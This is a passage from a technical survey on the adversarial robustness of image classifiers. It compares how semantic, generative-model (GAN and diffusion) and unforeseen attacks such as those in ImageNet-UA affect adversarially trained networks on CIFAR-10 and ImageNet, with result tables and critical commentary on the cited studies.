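The next table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. The first two networks are ResNet-50s and the other three are WideResNet-34s. AWP is a variant of adversarial training that perturbs the network's weights as well as the images. In the last two rows, the attack learned the order.

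| Attack | Ordinary ResNet | Mądry | Ordinary WideResNet | TRADES | AWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2 | 87.0 | 94.0 | 84.9 | 85.4 |
| L∞ noise, AutoAttack | 0.0 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 52.5 | 56.2 |
| L∞ noise, 20-step PGD | 0.0 | 53.5 | 0.0 | 55.8 | 59.4 |
| Hue | 81.8 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 65.7 | 67.5 |
| Saturation | 94.0 | 84.8 | 92.3 | 82.7 | 83.0 |
| Brightness | 92.1 | 77.0 | 89.1 | 69.7 | 68.3 |
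| Contrast | 93.7 | 79.9 | 91.3 | 70.7 | 70.8 |
| Rotation | 88.1 | 79.5 | 87.4 | 77.5 | 77.0 |
| All five semantic changes | 44.2 | 21.3 | 29.9 | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| All five plus L∞ noise | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

On ImageNet, Hsiung and colleagues tested three ResNet-50s. Fast-AT is a cheaper form of adversarial training.

| Attack | Ordinary | Mądry | Fast-AT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 62.4 | 53.8 |
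| L∞ noise, AutoAttack | 0.0 | 28.9 | 24.7 |
| L∞ noise, 20-step PGD | 0.0 | 33.5 | 27.5 |
| Hue | 50.9 | 38.1 | 27.8 |
| Saturation | 72.5 | 58.4 | 48.0 |
| Brightness | 69.2 | 53.6 | 42.0 |
| Contrast | 71.8 | 55.9 | 44.0 |
| Rotation | 68.2 | 51.0 | 38.6 |
| All five semantic changes | 20.6 | 9.0 | 3.6 |
| All five plus L∞ noise | 0.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 |

Some single changes do little harm. Changing saturation lowers every CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by less than 3 points, and rotation by up to 10° lowers the robust networks' accuracy by 7 to 8 points, about as much as the ordinary ones'. Hue does the most damage on ImageNet, where it lowers each network's accuracy by about 25 points. On CIFAR-10, the robust networks are more sensitive than the ordinary ones to brightness and contrast. Changing contrast alone lowers AWP's accuracy by 14.6 points, but the ordinary WideResNet's by only 2.7.

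The single-change figures probably overstate robustness. The hue attack defeated 14.4% of the images that the ordinary ResNet had classified correctly, and Hosseini and Poovendran fooled another ordinary network on more than 14% of images with one random hue shift. The networks differ, but the similar results suggest that gradient steps add little to a random guess about hue, much as Engstrom and colleagues found for rotation. With 1,000 random tries, Hosseini and Poovendran also cut their robust network's accuracy to 8.4%, far below the 70.8% in the table, though part of that gap comes from their looser limit on saturation.

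Combining the semantic changes lowers accuracy far more than any one of them does, even without noise. On the Mądry network, the drops from the five single attacks add up to 43 points. If each attack had defeated different images, 44% of the test images would still be classified correctly, but the combined attack left 21.3%, so at least 22 in every 100 images withstood every single attack and failed under the combination. Some of these failures may come from the longer search, since the combined attack tries the changes in several orders.

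Noise fools the Mądry network more often when it is combined with semantic changes. PGD alone lowers the network's accuracy from 87.0% to 53.5%, a loss of 39% of the images it classified correctly. Adding noise to the five semantic changes lowers accuracy from 21.3% to 3.7%, a loss of 83%. Even mild changes can make noise more effective. Brightness and contrast each lower accuracy by only 10.0 and 7.1 points on their own, but together with noise they lower it to 19.1%, well below the 53.5% for noise alone.

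The robust networks also did worse than the ordinary ones under the five semantic changes without noise. Lower clean accuracy explains only part of this, because the attack succeeded on 75.5% of the images that the Mądry network had classified correctly, compared with 53.6% for the ordinary ResNet. These results don't establish that robust training makes networks more fragile in general. The attack relies on gradients, and the rotation experiment showed that a gradient search can make an ordinary network look more robust than it is. Hsiung and colleagues found their search stronger than a grid over the five semantic settings, which makes the figures for combined changes more credible than those for single changes. But a stronger search could still change the comparison between ordinary and robust networks.

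AWP scores 7 points higher than the Mądry network under AutoAttack but 13 points lower under the five semantic changes. The difference in design may account for some of the 13-point gap, since the ordinary WideResNet is also weaker than the ordinary ResNet against those changes. Hsiung and colleagues ranked the ten leading CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench at the time, once by AutoAttack and once by their own attack. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.36 when their attack applied the changes in random order and 0.38 when it used a learned order.

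They conclude that tests inside the ball give an incomplete picture. The large drops in accuracy support this better than the rankings do, because with only ten networks, chance could easily produce a correlation anywhere between −0.6 and 0.6. The rankings from the two versions of their own attack correlated even less, at 0.16, so the composite ranking is not a stable standard either. The comparison does not include the strongest CIFAR-10 networks now available, the 2024 network of Bartoldson and colleagues and the 2025 transformer of Wu and colleagues, because it predates them.

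## How do attacks built with generative models affect robust classifiers?

An attack based on a formula can only tint, turn or bend a picture in the ways the formula allows. A generative model, a program that has learned to produce realistic pictures, gives the attacker far more choice, such as a new background, different hair or thicker fur. Training on small pixel changes gives little protection against the strongest of these attacks. The attack in *AdvDiffuser*, by Chen, Gao and colleagues, cut accuracy to below 1% on each of three robust ImageNet classifiers that score between 29% and 38% at the standard limit. We learn less about robust training from most newer attacks, because their inventors tested them mainly on ordinary classifiers or old, weak defences.

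### GANs and diffusion models

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and the discriminator learns to distinguish the generator's pictures from real photographs. An attacker needs only the trained generator. The generator's early layers mostly determine which objects appear and what shape they have, while its later layers add edges, colours and materials.

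Diffusion models, which also supply the synthetic images for robust training, learn from mixtures of a photograph x₀ and random noise:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · noise

The number ᾱₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step t increases. When it is 0.25, for example, the mixture contains half of each original pixel value plus 0.87 times the noise. The model learns to estimate the noise in such a mixture. To generate a picture, it removes a little noise at a time, often over hundreds of steps, and an attacker can interfere at any step.

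### Editing faces

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *SemanticAdv*, attack face recognition with a GAN that edits one attribute of a portrait, such as hair colour, glasses or a smile. The editing network first converts the portrait into a feature map, a large block of numbers that describes it, and then converts the feature map back into a picture. The attack computes one feature map for the original portrait and one for the edited portrait, then mixes them:

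mixed map = β × original map + (1 − β) × edited map

Here β contains a separate weight between 0 and 1 for every number in the map. The attack adjusts these weights by gradient steps until the recogniser makes the desired mistake. A penalty on differences between neighbouring weights keeps the result smooth.

In the main experiment, the edited face of one person had to pass as a particular other person. The four recognisers had only ordinary training, and their thresholds allowed one false match in 1,000. Averaged over 17 attributes, the attack succeeded at least 98.9% of the time on each recogniser. When Qiu and colleagues tried all 17 plain edits, such as dyed hair, on each person, no more than 0.31% of people passed as their target. This is not surprising, because impersonation is a demanding goal, but it shows that the attack needed to tune thousands of mixing weights to succeed.

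The evidence on robust training comes from a much smaller experiment. Qiu and colleagues trained a network to identify ten celebrities, using Mądry and colleagues' method with L∞ changes of up to 8/255. It correctly classified 86.7% of unaltered portraits, 46.7% under 20-step PGD and 10% under the attribute attack. An ordinary network correctly classified 93.3% of unaltered portraits and none under either attack.

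With ten people to choose from, random guessing would also score 10%. The test set was probably very small, because all these percentages are multiples of one thirtieth. That would fit about 30 portraits, with 14 classified correctly under PGD and 3 under the attribute attack. If so, the true accuracy could be from about 28% to 66% under PGD and from about 2% to 27% under the attribute attack. The attribute attack seems stronger than PGD on this network, but we can't tell from this experiment by how much.

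### Changing a generator's inner layers

SemanticAdv needs a list of attributes. Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Distributional Robustness*, avoid choosing any by altering the values inside a GAN while it generates a picture. They used BigGAN, a large generator trained on ImageNet. If gᵢ is the generator's i-th layer and a is its input, the altered layer gives

gᵢ(a) + pᵢ × σᵢ

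The attack sets a number pᵢ for each value that the layer produces. The factor σᵢ is that value's typical variation, so pᵢ measures the change relative to that variation. The size of the attack is the Euclidean length of the vector of all the pᵢ.

For every picture, Dunn and colleagues picked a wrong class at random and searched for a small change that made the classifier choose it. In one example, the classifier labelled a volcano a "goldfish" after the attack darkened the sky, added erupting lava and slightly flattened the slope. A person who did not know the purpose of the study checked the pictures, and the results exclude those that no longer showed the original class.

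The table gives the average size of a successful change when the attack could alter all layers or only some. Larger numbers mean the classifier was harder to fool, but sizes are comparable only within a column. The two robust networks are ResNet-50s, one trained on L2 attacks and the other on L∞ attacks of up to 4/255. EfficientNet-B4 had no adversarial training but is much more accurate on clean images than the others.

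| Classifier | All layers | First six | Middle six | Last six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, L2-trained | 36 | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| ResNet-50, L∞-trained | 35 | 29 | 22 | 102 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 36 | 97 | 22 | 24 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 4.2 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

Changes to the last six layers affect fine details and textures. The robust networks withstood changes of this kind 14 to 19 times as large as the ordinary ResNet-50 did. Changes to the first six layers affect the shapes of objects and the scene as a whole. The robust networks were fooled by changes of this kind about a third as large as those needed to fool the ordinary ResNet-50.

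Dunn and colleagues suggest that an ordinary classifier relies mainly on low-level features such as texture. Robust training teaches a network to ignore these, since small pixel changes can alter them, so it has to rely more on high-level features. But the training doesn't ensure that it uses those features sensibly. It might learn that a certain background usually goes with a certain object, and an attack on the background would then fool it. They also think some of the fine-detail changes made in the last layers may fall inside or near the ball that the robust networks trained on.

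The explanation fits the results, though the experiment did not measure which features each network used. In a similar test on handwritten digits, however, robust training neither helped nor hurt against high-level changes, perhaps because simple digits have few high-level features to change.

In the table Dunn and colleagues report, robust training makes a classifier easier to fool with semantic changes only when the attacker must leave the generative model's later layers alone. An attacker who can alter every layer needs a change more than eight times as large to fool the robust networks as to fool the ordinary ResNet-50. Calling adversarial training "counterproductive" against semantic changes, as they do, is therefore too strong. EfficientNet complicates the comparison because it is as hard to fool as the robust networks when the attack can use all layers, and as hard to fool as the ordinary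 ResNet-50 when the attack can use only the first six.

The sizes are also rough. An attack on all layers can make any change that an attack on the middle six can, so its smallest successful change cannot be larger. Yet for the L2-trained network, the sizes found were 36 with all layers and only 21 with the middle six, so the search over all layers evidently missed smaller changes.

The size of the reported change also depends on how quickly the search succeeds. The search starts with a size limit of 1. After each step, it multiplies the limit by 1.03 and adds 0.1, until the attack succeeds. The limit reaches 33 after about 72 steps and 89 after about 104, so taking about 44% more steps makes the reported change nearly three times as large. Some of the ordinary network's apparent strength in the first six layers could therefore come from a slower search, much as weak gradient searches exaggerated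 an ordinary network's resistance to rotation.

### AdvDiffuser

AdvDiffuser attacks a photograph by using a diffusion model to recreate it from noise, making small adversarial changes along the way. It first computes a mask m, with values near 1 for pixels that matter most to the classifier's score for the correct class and near 0 for those that matter little. The high values usually cover the main object. The attack then starts from pure noise and repeats three operations.

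1. The diffusion model removes a little noise. It knows the correct class, so it steers towards a realistic picture of, say, a dog.
2. PGD changes the picture slightly to raise the classifier's loss. It takes up to 25 steps on ImageNet and one on CIFAR-10, and stops early if the classifier is already wrong.
3. The attack adds a matching amount of noise to the original photograph and blends it in:

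new picture = m × noisy original + (1 − m) × attacked picture

The mask might be 0.9 on the dog's face and 0.1 on the grass. The new picture then takes 90% of its value from the original on the face and 10% on the grass, so the dog stays close to the photograph while the grass can change freely.

At each step, an L2 limit keeps the adversarial change smaller than the noise the diffusion model handles at that step. The next round of denoising removes whatever looks like artificial noise, while changes that could belong in a real photograph tend to survive. The cycle runs 400 times on ImageNet and 100 times on CIFAR-10, with no limit on the total change.

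Chen and colleagues gave the attack full access to each classifier. The table compares the resulting accuracy with the best known robust accuracy inside the usual ball.

| Robust classifier | Limit of the ball | Accuracy inside the ball (%) | Accuracy under AdvDiffuser (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Salman's WideResNet-50-2 | L∞ 4/255 | 38.1 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet, Salman's ResNet-50 | L∞ 4/255 | 34.9 | 0.2 |
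| ImageNet, Engstrom's ResNet-50 | L∞ 4/255 | 29.2 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10, Rebuffi's, extra real images | L2 0.5 | 82.32 | 9.81 |
| CIFAR-10, Gowal's | L2 0.5 | 80.53 | 11.10 |
| CIFAR-10, Rebuffi's, synthetic images | L2 0.5 | 80.42 | 11.77 |

The original caption for the CIFAR-10 results calls them attack success rates, but they are almost certainly the accuracy remaining after the attack. The same column gives 0.27% for an ordinary network with no defence, and an attack that fooled the robust networks about 10% of the time is very unlikely to fool an undefended one less often. Read as accuracy, the results mean that the attack succeeded on roughly nine in ten CIFAR-10 images against the robust networks, so the paper's claim of near 100% success holds only for ImageNet.

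An earlier attack without a fixed distance limit, the geometry-aware attack, also reduced the ImageNet classifiers' accuracy to between 1.0% and 5.6%. It had won the 2021 competition for unrestricted attacks on ImageNet. AdvDiffuser reduced accuracy slightly more, with much smaller changes as measured by LPIPS, which compares two pictures through the internal features of a neural network and gives 0 for identical pictures. On the robust ImageNet classifiers, AdvDiffuser's images averaged 0.05, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for the geometry-aware attack. Its changes were not smaller in L∞, since it may change a few pixels a great deal. Chen and colleagues relied on such measures and did not ask people to label the resulting images.

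The geometry-aware attack hardly worked on CIFAR-10, where all three robust networks kept at least 80% accuracy. An attack can therefore fail even when it has no distance limit and full access to the classifier.

AdvDiffuser can also generate images without starting from a photograph. Chen and colleagues tested this on a classifier that labels faces as male or female. The classifier had been adversarially trained and was 76.5% accurate under PGD at L∞ 8/255. The generated faces fooled it 99.1% of the time. An older GAN attack, which searches for random inputs that make the generator produce a misleading face, succeeded 91.1% of the time and more often produced incoherent faces.

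The robust classifiers in the table date from 2019 to 2021. Some newer networks score higher inside the ball. For example, the CIFAR-10 transformers of Wu and colleagues score 86.06% at L2 0.5. That four-point gain gives little reason to expect a large gain against AdvDiffuser, but the experiment would be easy to run.

### A learned distribution in place of a distance limit

AdvDiffuser is a recipe that works, without a formal statement of which changes it allows. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, offer one. They treat an attack as drawing a random image x from a distribution with two factors:

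p(x) ∝ exp(−c · f(x)) × p_sim(x)

The loss f is low when the classifier gives the wrong answer the attacker wants, so the first factor is higher for images that fool the classifier, and the constant c sets how much higher. The second factor, p_sim, is high for images similar to the original.

p_sim can be a bell curve centred on the original picture, falling as the squared L2 distance from it grows. This acts as a soft L2 limit, making distant images very unlikely rather than forbidding them. But similarity does not have to be based on distance, and Zhang and colleagues replace the bell curve with a generative model that has learned what pictures with the same meaning look like.

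Suppose the original is a handwritten 7, and the attacker is choosing between a copy shifted by two pixels and a copy with a faint smudge. Suppose also that the first factor is 0.5 for the shifted digit and 0.9 for the smudged one. Because the shift changes many pixels, a bell curve might give the shifted digit a similarity weight of 1 and the smudged one a weight of 100. The products are 0.5 and 90, so the attack nearly always picks the smudged digit. A model that has learned that shifted digits keep their meaning might reverse the weights. The products are then 50 and 0.9, and the attack picks the shifted digit about 98% of the time.

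Zhang and colleagues train a generative model separately for each original image, which takes a long time. For digits, they shift, rotate and distort the original many times, then train a small model on the results. Whoever selects the transformations decides which changes preserve the image's meaning. For ImageNet photographs, they train a large diffusion model a little further on the one picture under attack.

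The attack on digits samples an image by repeatedly moving the pixel values towards higher p(x) and adding a little random noise. The ImageNet version nudges each denoising step in a direction that lowers f.

For the digit experiment, Zhang and colleagues made 1,800 attacked images with each method, each meant to be classified as a particular wrong digit. They tuned the methods so that people could still recognise the original digit in about 90% of the images, which is a fairer basis for comparison than an equal distance from the original images. The first column in the table shows the success rate against the adversarially trained digit network of Mądry and colleagues, to which the attacks had full access. The other columns show the success rates of the same images against two other defended networks that the attacks had not used.

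| Attack | Mądry network, full access (%) | Adversarially trained ResNet (%) | Network with certified defence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 25.3 | 7.2 | 10.7 |
| Bell-curve similarity | 30.2 | 8.8 | 12.3 |
| StAdv warping | 29.4 | 11.5 | 20.8 |
| Learned similarity | 100.0 | 18.5 | 39.2 |

The learned method scores 100% against the Mądry network because it rejects images that do not fool that network and draws new ones. The table does not show how many draws that took. The last two columns are better evidence, because the attack had no access to the networks tested there. In those columns, the learned method's success rate is roughly 1.6 to 3.7 times that of the other methods.

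Zhang and colleagues also generated images from the first factor alone, with no original to stay close to. The results were vague shapes for an ordinary digit network, but legible digits of the target class for the adversarially trained one. This helps explain why PGD did poorly. To fool a robust network, PGD has to add parts of the target digit to the original, and people soon stop recognising the original. An attack that uses a learned similarity can make other changes, such as moving or bending the strokes.

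On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues ran the full-access attack against only one model, an ordinary ResNet-50. It succeeded 84.5% to 91.3% of the time, depending on c.

### SemDiff and ScoreAdv

Later diffusion attacks differ mainly in where they interfere with the model. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SemDiff*, change values in the deepest layer of the denoising network, which describe the overall content of the picture. They first train a small function for each of several named attributes. When the function for "smiling" shifts the deep values, the generated person smiles more. The attack then looks for a weight wᵢ for each attribute that minimises

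loss(target class, attacked classifier) + λ₁ · loss(true class, second classifier) + λ₂ · Σ|wᵢ|

The first term favors edits that make the attacked classifier misclassify the image. The second favors edits that leave another classifier's prediction correct, and the third keeps the edits small. SemDiff makes these edits only in the early denoising steps, when the model sets the general layout. The later steps fill in the detail.

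SemDiff succeeded between 94.6% and 100% of the time against ordinary networks on faces, animals and ImageNet pictures. To separate the effect of the named attributes from that of any hidden adversarial pattern, Dai and colleagues trained one set of attribute functions partly to fool the classifier and a second set without that goal. When the task was to make a classifier mislabel women as men, the first set always succeeded, with an average weight of 0.174. The second set still succeeded 76.6% of the time, but with an average weight of 0.414.

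The classifier did react to recognisable changes in a face, unlike the recognisers in SemanticAdv, but making a classifier confuse two classes is much easier than impersonating a specific person. Changing only the smile fooled it in 90.6% of cases when the attack could make the change as large as necessary. Dai and colleagues suspect that men smile less than women in the training photographs, and that the classifier learned to use this as a clue.

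They also argue that AdvDiffuser's images resemble ordinary pixel attacks, with visible specks and little change in meaning. Their test with JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, partly supports this. Compression reduced AdvDiffuser's success rate on an ordinary ResNet-50 from 97.9% to 52.4%, and SemDiff's from 98.8% to 71.3%. But faint patterns are enough to fool an ordinary network. A robust ImageNet classifier already resists many such patterns, so the images AdvDiffuser makes against one may survive compression better.

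Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, keep AdvDiffuser's general design but replace the PGD search at each step with a single nudge:

picture ← picture + s · σₜ² · (gradient of log probability of the target class)

Here σₜ² is the amount of random noise at step t, and s sets the strength of the attack. After finishing a picture, ScoreAdv also uses the classifier's gradient to improve the starting noise, then generates the picture again, three times in all. It uses a mask to preserve the main object, as AdvDiffuser does.

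With full access to four ordinary ImageNet networks, ScoreAdv made them choose a particular wrong class for 88.7% to 100% of images. Three other recent diffusion attacks, VENOM, NatADiff and AdvAD, reached 96.2% to 98.6% on an ordinary ResNet-50, compared with ScoreAdv's 97.6%. The four attacks differ much more when the attacker gives the same images to another network. ScoreAdv's images fooled an ordinary vision transformer 40.1% of the time, while the other three attacks' images fooled it 6.6% to 17.2% of the time.

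### Transferred attacks on older defences

As far as the published set-ups show, the ImageNet tests of these later attacks on adversarially trained networks used transfer. The attacker makes images with full access to one network, usually an ordinary one, and then submits them to the defended network, which wasn't used to make them. If the images don't fool the defended network, that may only mean that the two networks make different mistakes.

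The defended networks are also old. One is an Inception-v3 trained on simple pixel attacks. Another is an Inception-ResNet-v2 trained on attacks made against several other networks, a method called ensemble adversarial training. Neither had the many-step PGD training that Mądry and colleagues introduced. The table shows how often different attacks fooled them, including NCF (Natural Color Fool), which recolours photographs using a library of realistic colours.

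| Attack | Tested by | Images made against | Success on Inception-v3 (%) | Success on Inception-ResNet-v2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned similarity | Zhang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 51.4 | 46.5 |
| NCF | Zhang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 61.1 | 53.3 |
| NCF | Huang and Tang | Inception-v3 | 42.5 | 27.8 |
| AdvDiffuser | Huang and Tang | Inception-v3 | 46.2 | 32.9 |
| ScoreAdv | Huang and Tang | Inception-v3 | 57.6 | 48.1 |
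| AdvDiffuser | Dai and colleagues | ResNet-50 | not tested | 59.4 |
| SemDiff | Dai and colleagues | ResNet-50 | not tested | 64.9 |

The same attack can have very different success rates in different papers. AdvDiffuser fooled what appears to be the same Inception-ResNet-v2 59.4% of the time in one test and 32.9% in another, and NCF's two results differ by 25 percentage points. The papers used different source networks and images, and they also defined success differently. Zhang and colleagues counted any wrong answer on ImageNet, while Huang and Tang required a specific wrong answer. Attacks can therefore be ranked meaningfully only within one paper.

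NCF beat the learned-similarity attack on both networks, but people could spot its changes more easily. Zhang and colleagues showed people an original next to its altered version and asked which one a computer had modified. People chose wrongly 2.6% of the time for NCF and 25.4% of the time for the learned-similarity attack at the setting in the table. A rate of 50% would mean that they could not tell the images apart.

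These defences give little protection even against plain PGD. Huang and Tang made PGD images against an ordinary Inception-v3. The images fooled nine other ordinary networks 18.9% of the time on average, the defended Inception-v3 30.8% of the time and the defended Inception-ResNet-v2 19.0% of the time. The defended Inception-v3 may have been an easier target because it shares the attacked network's design, but neither defended network resisted even transferred pixel noise better than the average ordinary one. The two networks' failures against ScoreAdv or SemDiff are therefore weak evidence about the PGD-trained classifiers that lead RobustBench.

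## Does robustness inside the ball carry over to attacks nobody trained for?

Training a classifier on small pixel changes also makes it harder to fool with many attacks it wasn't trained on, but its accuracy under those attacks is often half its robust accuracy or less. The benefit is large against other kinds of pixel noise and slight recolouring, but small against warping. Beyond a certain point, raising robust accuracy inside the ball adds little or no protection outside it.

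Most of the evidence comes from suites that run many attacks on many classifiers under the same conditions. An attack counts as unforeseen if nobody used that kind of attack to train or tune the classifier being tested.

### A score for six unforeseen attacks

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, introduced a suite named ImageNet-UA. They adversarially trained 48 networks on a 100-class part of ImageNet, using eight attacks at various strengths. Two of the eight were the usual L∞ and L2 attacks. The other six served as unforeseen attacks on networks trained with those two:

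- L1 limits the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values.
- Elastic is a smoothed version of StAdv's warping.
- JPEG alters the frequency values that a JPEG file stores in place of pixels.
- Fog, Snow and Gabor cover the picture with artificial fog, snowflakes or striped noise, which the attacker adjusts to do the most damage.

Raw accuracies under different attacks are hard to compare, because thick fog is harder to see through than a few snowflakes. Kang and colleagues therefore divide a classifier's accuracy by the best accuracy they could reach by training on the attack itself:

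UAR(A) = 100 × [Acc(A, ε₁) + … + Acc(A, ε₆)] / [ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆)]

Acc(A, ε₁) is the classifier's accuracy under attack A at strength ε₁, and ATA(A, ε₁) is the best accuracy from training on A. If a classifier averages 30% over the six strengths of Snow, and networks trained on Snow average 60%, the classifier scores 50 for Snow. mUAR is the mean of the six unforeseen scores.

The range of strengths matters. One L2-trained network seemed to resist Elastic well at low strengths but failed at high ones.

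The table shows how the scores changed with the size of the L∞ changes used in training, in brightness steps out of 255.

| L∞ training size | Clean accuracy (%) | Score on L∞ attacks | Mean score on unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 2 | 85.5 | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
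| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Both scores rise up to size 4, and the unforeseen score triples. Between sizes 4 and 32, the L∞ score rises from 72.1 to 88.1 while the unforeseen score falls from 42.3 to 31.8. Somebody who looked only at the L∞ scores would pick size 16 or 32 and get less protection against unforeseen attacks than at size 4.

Kang and colleagues conclude that training at large sizes fits the network to L∞ changes at the expense of other kinds. Lower clean accuracy probably also explains some of the decline in the unforeseen score. Between sizes 4 and 32, clean accuracy falls by 16% and the unforeseen score by 25%. The decline starts only above size 8, and the usual limit for ImageNet is 4, so the study provides no evidence that robust training at the usual size does harm. It does show that a better L∞ score can come with worse results on other kinds of changes.

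Training on L2 changes worked better than training on L∞ changes. The best L2-trained network scored 50.7 on unforeseen attacks and still scored 79.6 on L∞ attacks. Training on both kinds at once took twice as much computation and raised the score on unforeseen attacks only to 50.9.

### Attacks on the settings of a distortion

In a much larger 2023 version of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues moved to the full 1,000 classes of ImageNet and assembled nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new. Each attack has the form

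x′ = A(x, δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here A is a program that distorts the image x, and δ is a list of hidden settings for the distortion. In the Wood attack, for example, A overlays rings like the grain of a plank, and δ controls the sine waves that produce the rings. PGD adjusts δ the way it would adjust pixel values. The limit ε applies to the settings, so the pixel values may change a great deal.

Eight core attacks make up the benchmark:

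| Attack | What it does to the picture |
|---|---|
| Wood | overlays concentric rings |
| Glitch | greys the picture, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colour channels in each bar |
| JPEG | alters the frequency values of the compressed picture |
| Gabor | covers parts of the picture with striped noise |
| Kaleidoscope | overlays coloured polygons and adjusts their colours and edges |
| Pixel | makes blocks of the picture look coarse, each to a different degree |
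| Elastic | warps the picture smoothly |
| Snow | adds snowflakes and adjusts the brightness of each |

Following the gradient makes these attacks much stronger than random guessing does. In one comparison, average accuracy was 74.1% when the attacker tried 1,000 random settings per image and 7.2% when the attacker followed the gradient. Engstrom and colleagues found the opposite for rotations and shifts, where ten random guesses beat gradient steps. This is probably because a rotation and shift involve only three numbers, which are easy to guess, while a snow attack has a setting for every snowflake.

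The final score, UA2 (Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy), is the plain average of the accuracies under the eight core attacks, each at a medium strength:

UA2 = (1/8) × Σ Acc(A, ε_A)

Unlike mUAR, it does not adjust for how hard each attack is. People still named the right class for 91.2% of the attacked images, compared with 95.4% of clean ones, so most of the attacks leave the subject recognisable.

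The table gives results for seven networks, in per cent. The L∞ column shows accuracy under 50 steps of PGD at 4/255, and the last four columns show accuracy under half of the attacks that make up UA2.

| Network | Clean | L∞ | UA2 | JPEG | Wood | Elastic | Kaleidoscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, L∞-trained | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 6.9 | 23.9 | 11.8 | 0.7 |
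| ResNet-50, L2-trained | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 39.7 | 19.4 | 11.9 | 0.3 |
| ConvNeXt-base, L∞-trained | 76.1 | 58.0 | 22.3 | 39.0 | 47.9 | 23.8 | 2.5 |
| ViT-base, L∞-trained | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 | 52.6 | 47.2 | 26.3 | 8.1 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 34.4 | 39.1 | 16.1 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, not adversarially trained | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 | 14.3 | 39.7 | 42.6 | 46.2 |

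For a given architecture, robust training helps against unforeseen attacks. It raised the UA2 of a ResNet-50 from 1.6% to 10.0%. A robust ConvNeXt scored 22.3%, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary one of about the same size. But the robust networks lose most of their advantage against attacks outside the ball. The ResNet-50's accuracy drops from 38.9% inside the ball to 10.0% outside it, and the ConvNeXt's from 58.0% to 22.3%.

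The benefit also varies widely between attacks. L∞ training raised the ResNet-50's accuracy by 14 to 18 points under Wood, Snow and Glitch, but by less than one point under Kaleidoscope and Gabor.

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as a stronger baseline than L∞ training, because it gave the ResNet-50 a UA2 of 13.9% instead of 10.0%. Over the seven attacks other than JPEG, however, the L2-trained network averages 10.2% and the L∞-trained one 10.4%, so the advantage of L2 training on this benchmark may be limited to JPEG.

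Kaufmann and colleagues also ran the attacks with random settings. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 55.2% and the L∞-trained one 40.6%. Each kept about three quarters of its clean accuracy, so robust training gave no extra resistance to snow or wood grain themselves. When the attacker optimised the settings, the ordinary network kept 2% of its clean accuracy and the robust one 18%. For this pair of networks, only some resistance to the attacker's search for harmful settings carried over.

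### Networks with no adversarial training

DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from 142 million images without labels, has the highest UA2 in the table. One of the paper's tables lists its accuracy as 27.7% for L∞ and 27.2% for UA2, but another lists 15.3% and 27.7%. The second pair is correct, because the accuracies under the eight core attacks average 27.7%, and a separate test of DINOv2 also gives 15.3% for L∞.

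That L∞ figure overstated DINOv2's robustness. Two versions of Auto-PGD, a stronger attack, reduced its accuracy to 0.0% even at a limit of 2/255. At 4/255, the same attacks lowered the robust ResNet-50's accuracy only from 38.9% to 33.8%. The PGD results were already suspect. Quadrupling the limit from 2/255 to 8/255 lowered DINOv2's accuracy only from 16.7% to 14.4%, so PGD was probably getting stuck.

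The UA2 attacks also use plain PGD, so DINOv2's 27.7% is probably too high. Its 14.3% under JPEG looks particularly doubtful, since the other modern networks without adversarial training in the paper's main table all score 0.0% there. DINOv2 leads the best robust network by only 1.9 points, too little to show that it is more robust. ConvNeXt-V2-large is better evidence that ordinary progress in computer vision helps, because PGD works well enough on it to reduce its L∞ accuracy to zero. Its UA2 is 19.2%, twelve times that of the ordinary ResNet-50.

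DINOv2 also came first in a more recent comparison of 36 vision models, none of them trained on Lp attacks. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested random colour and contrast changes, two families of geometric masks, added objects, common corruptions such as blur, and artistic renditions. The attacks fooled the largest DINOv2 on 10.3% of images on average and a ResNet-50 on nearly half. Zimmerli and colleagues fitted this formula to the average success rate in per cent:

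success rate = 137.67 − 0.46 × log₁₀(training images) − 12.53 × log₁₀(weights)

It implies that a network with ten times as many weights is fooled about 12.5 percentage points less often, while a network trained on ten times as many images is fooled only half a point less often. The two effects are hard to separate because larger networks were usually also trained on more images.

None of these attacks uses gradients to look for a network's weak points, so the comparison resembles ImageNet-UA with random settings. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 55.2% on ImageNet-UA with random settings and 1.6% with optimised ones. Zimmerli and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest checking whether their trends hold for gradient-based attacks.

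### Which kinds of robustness go together?

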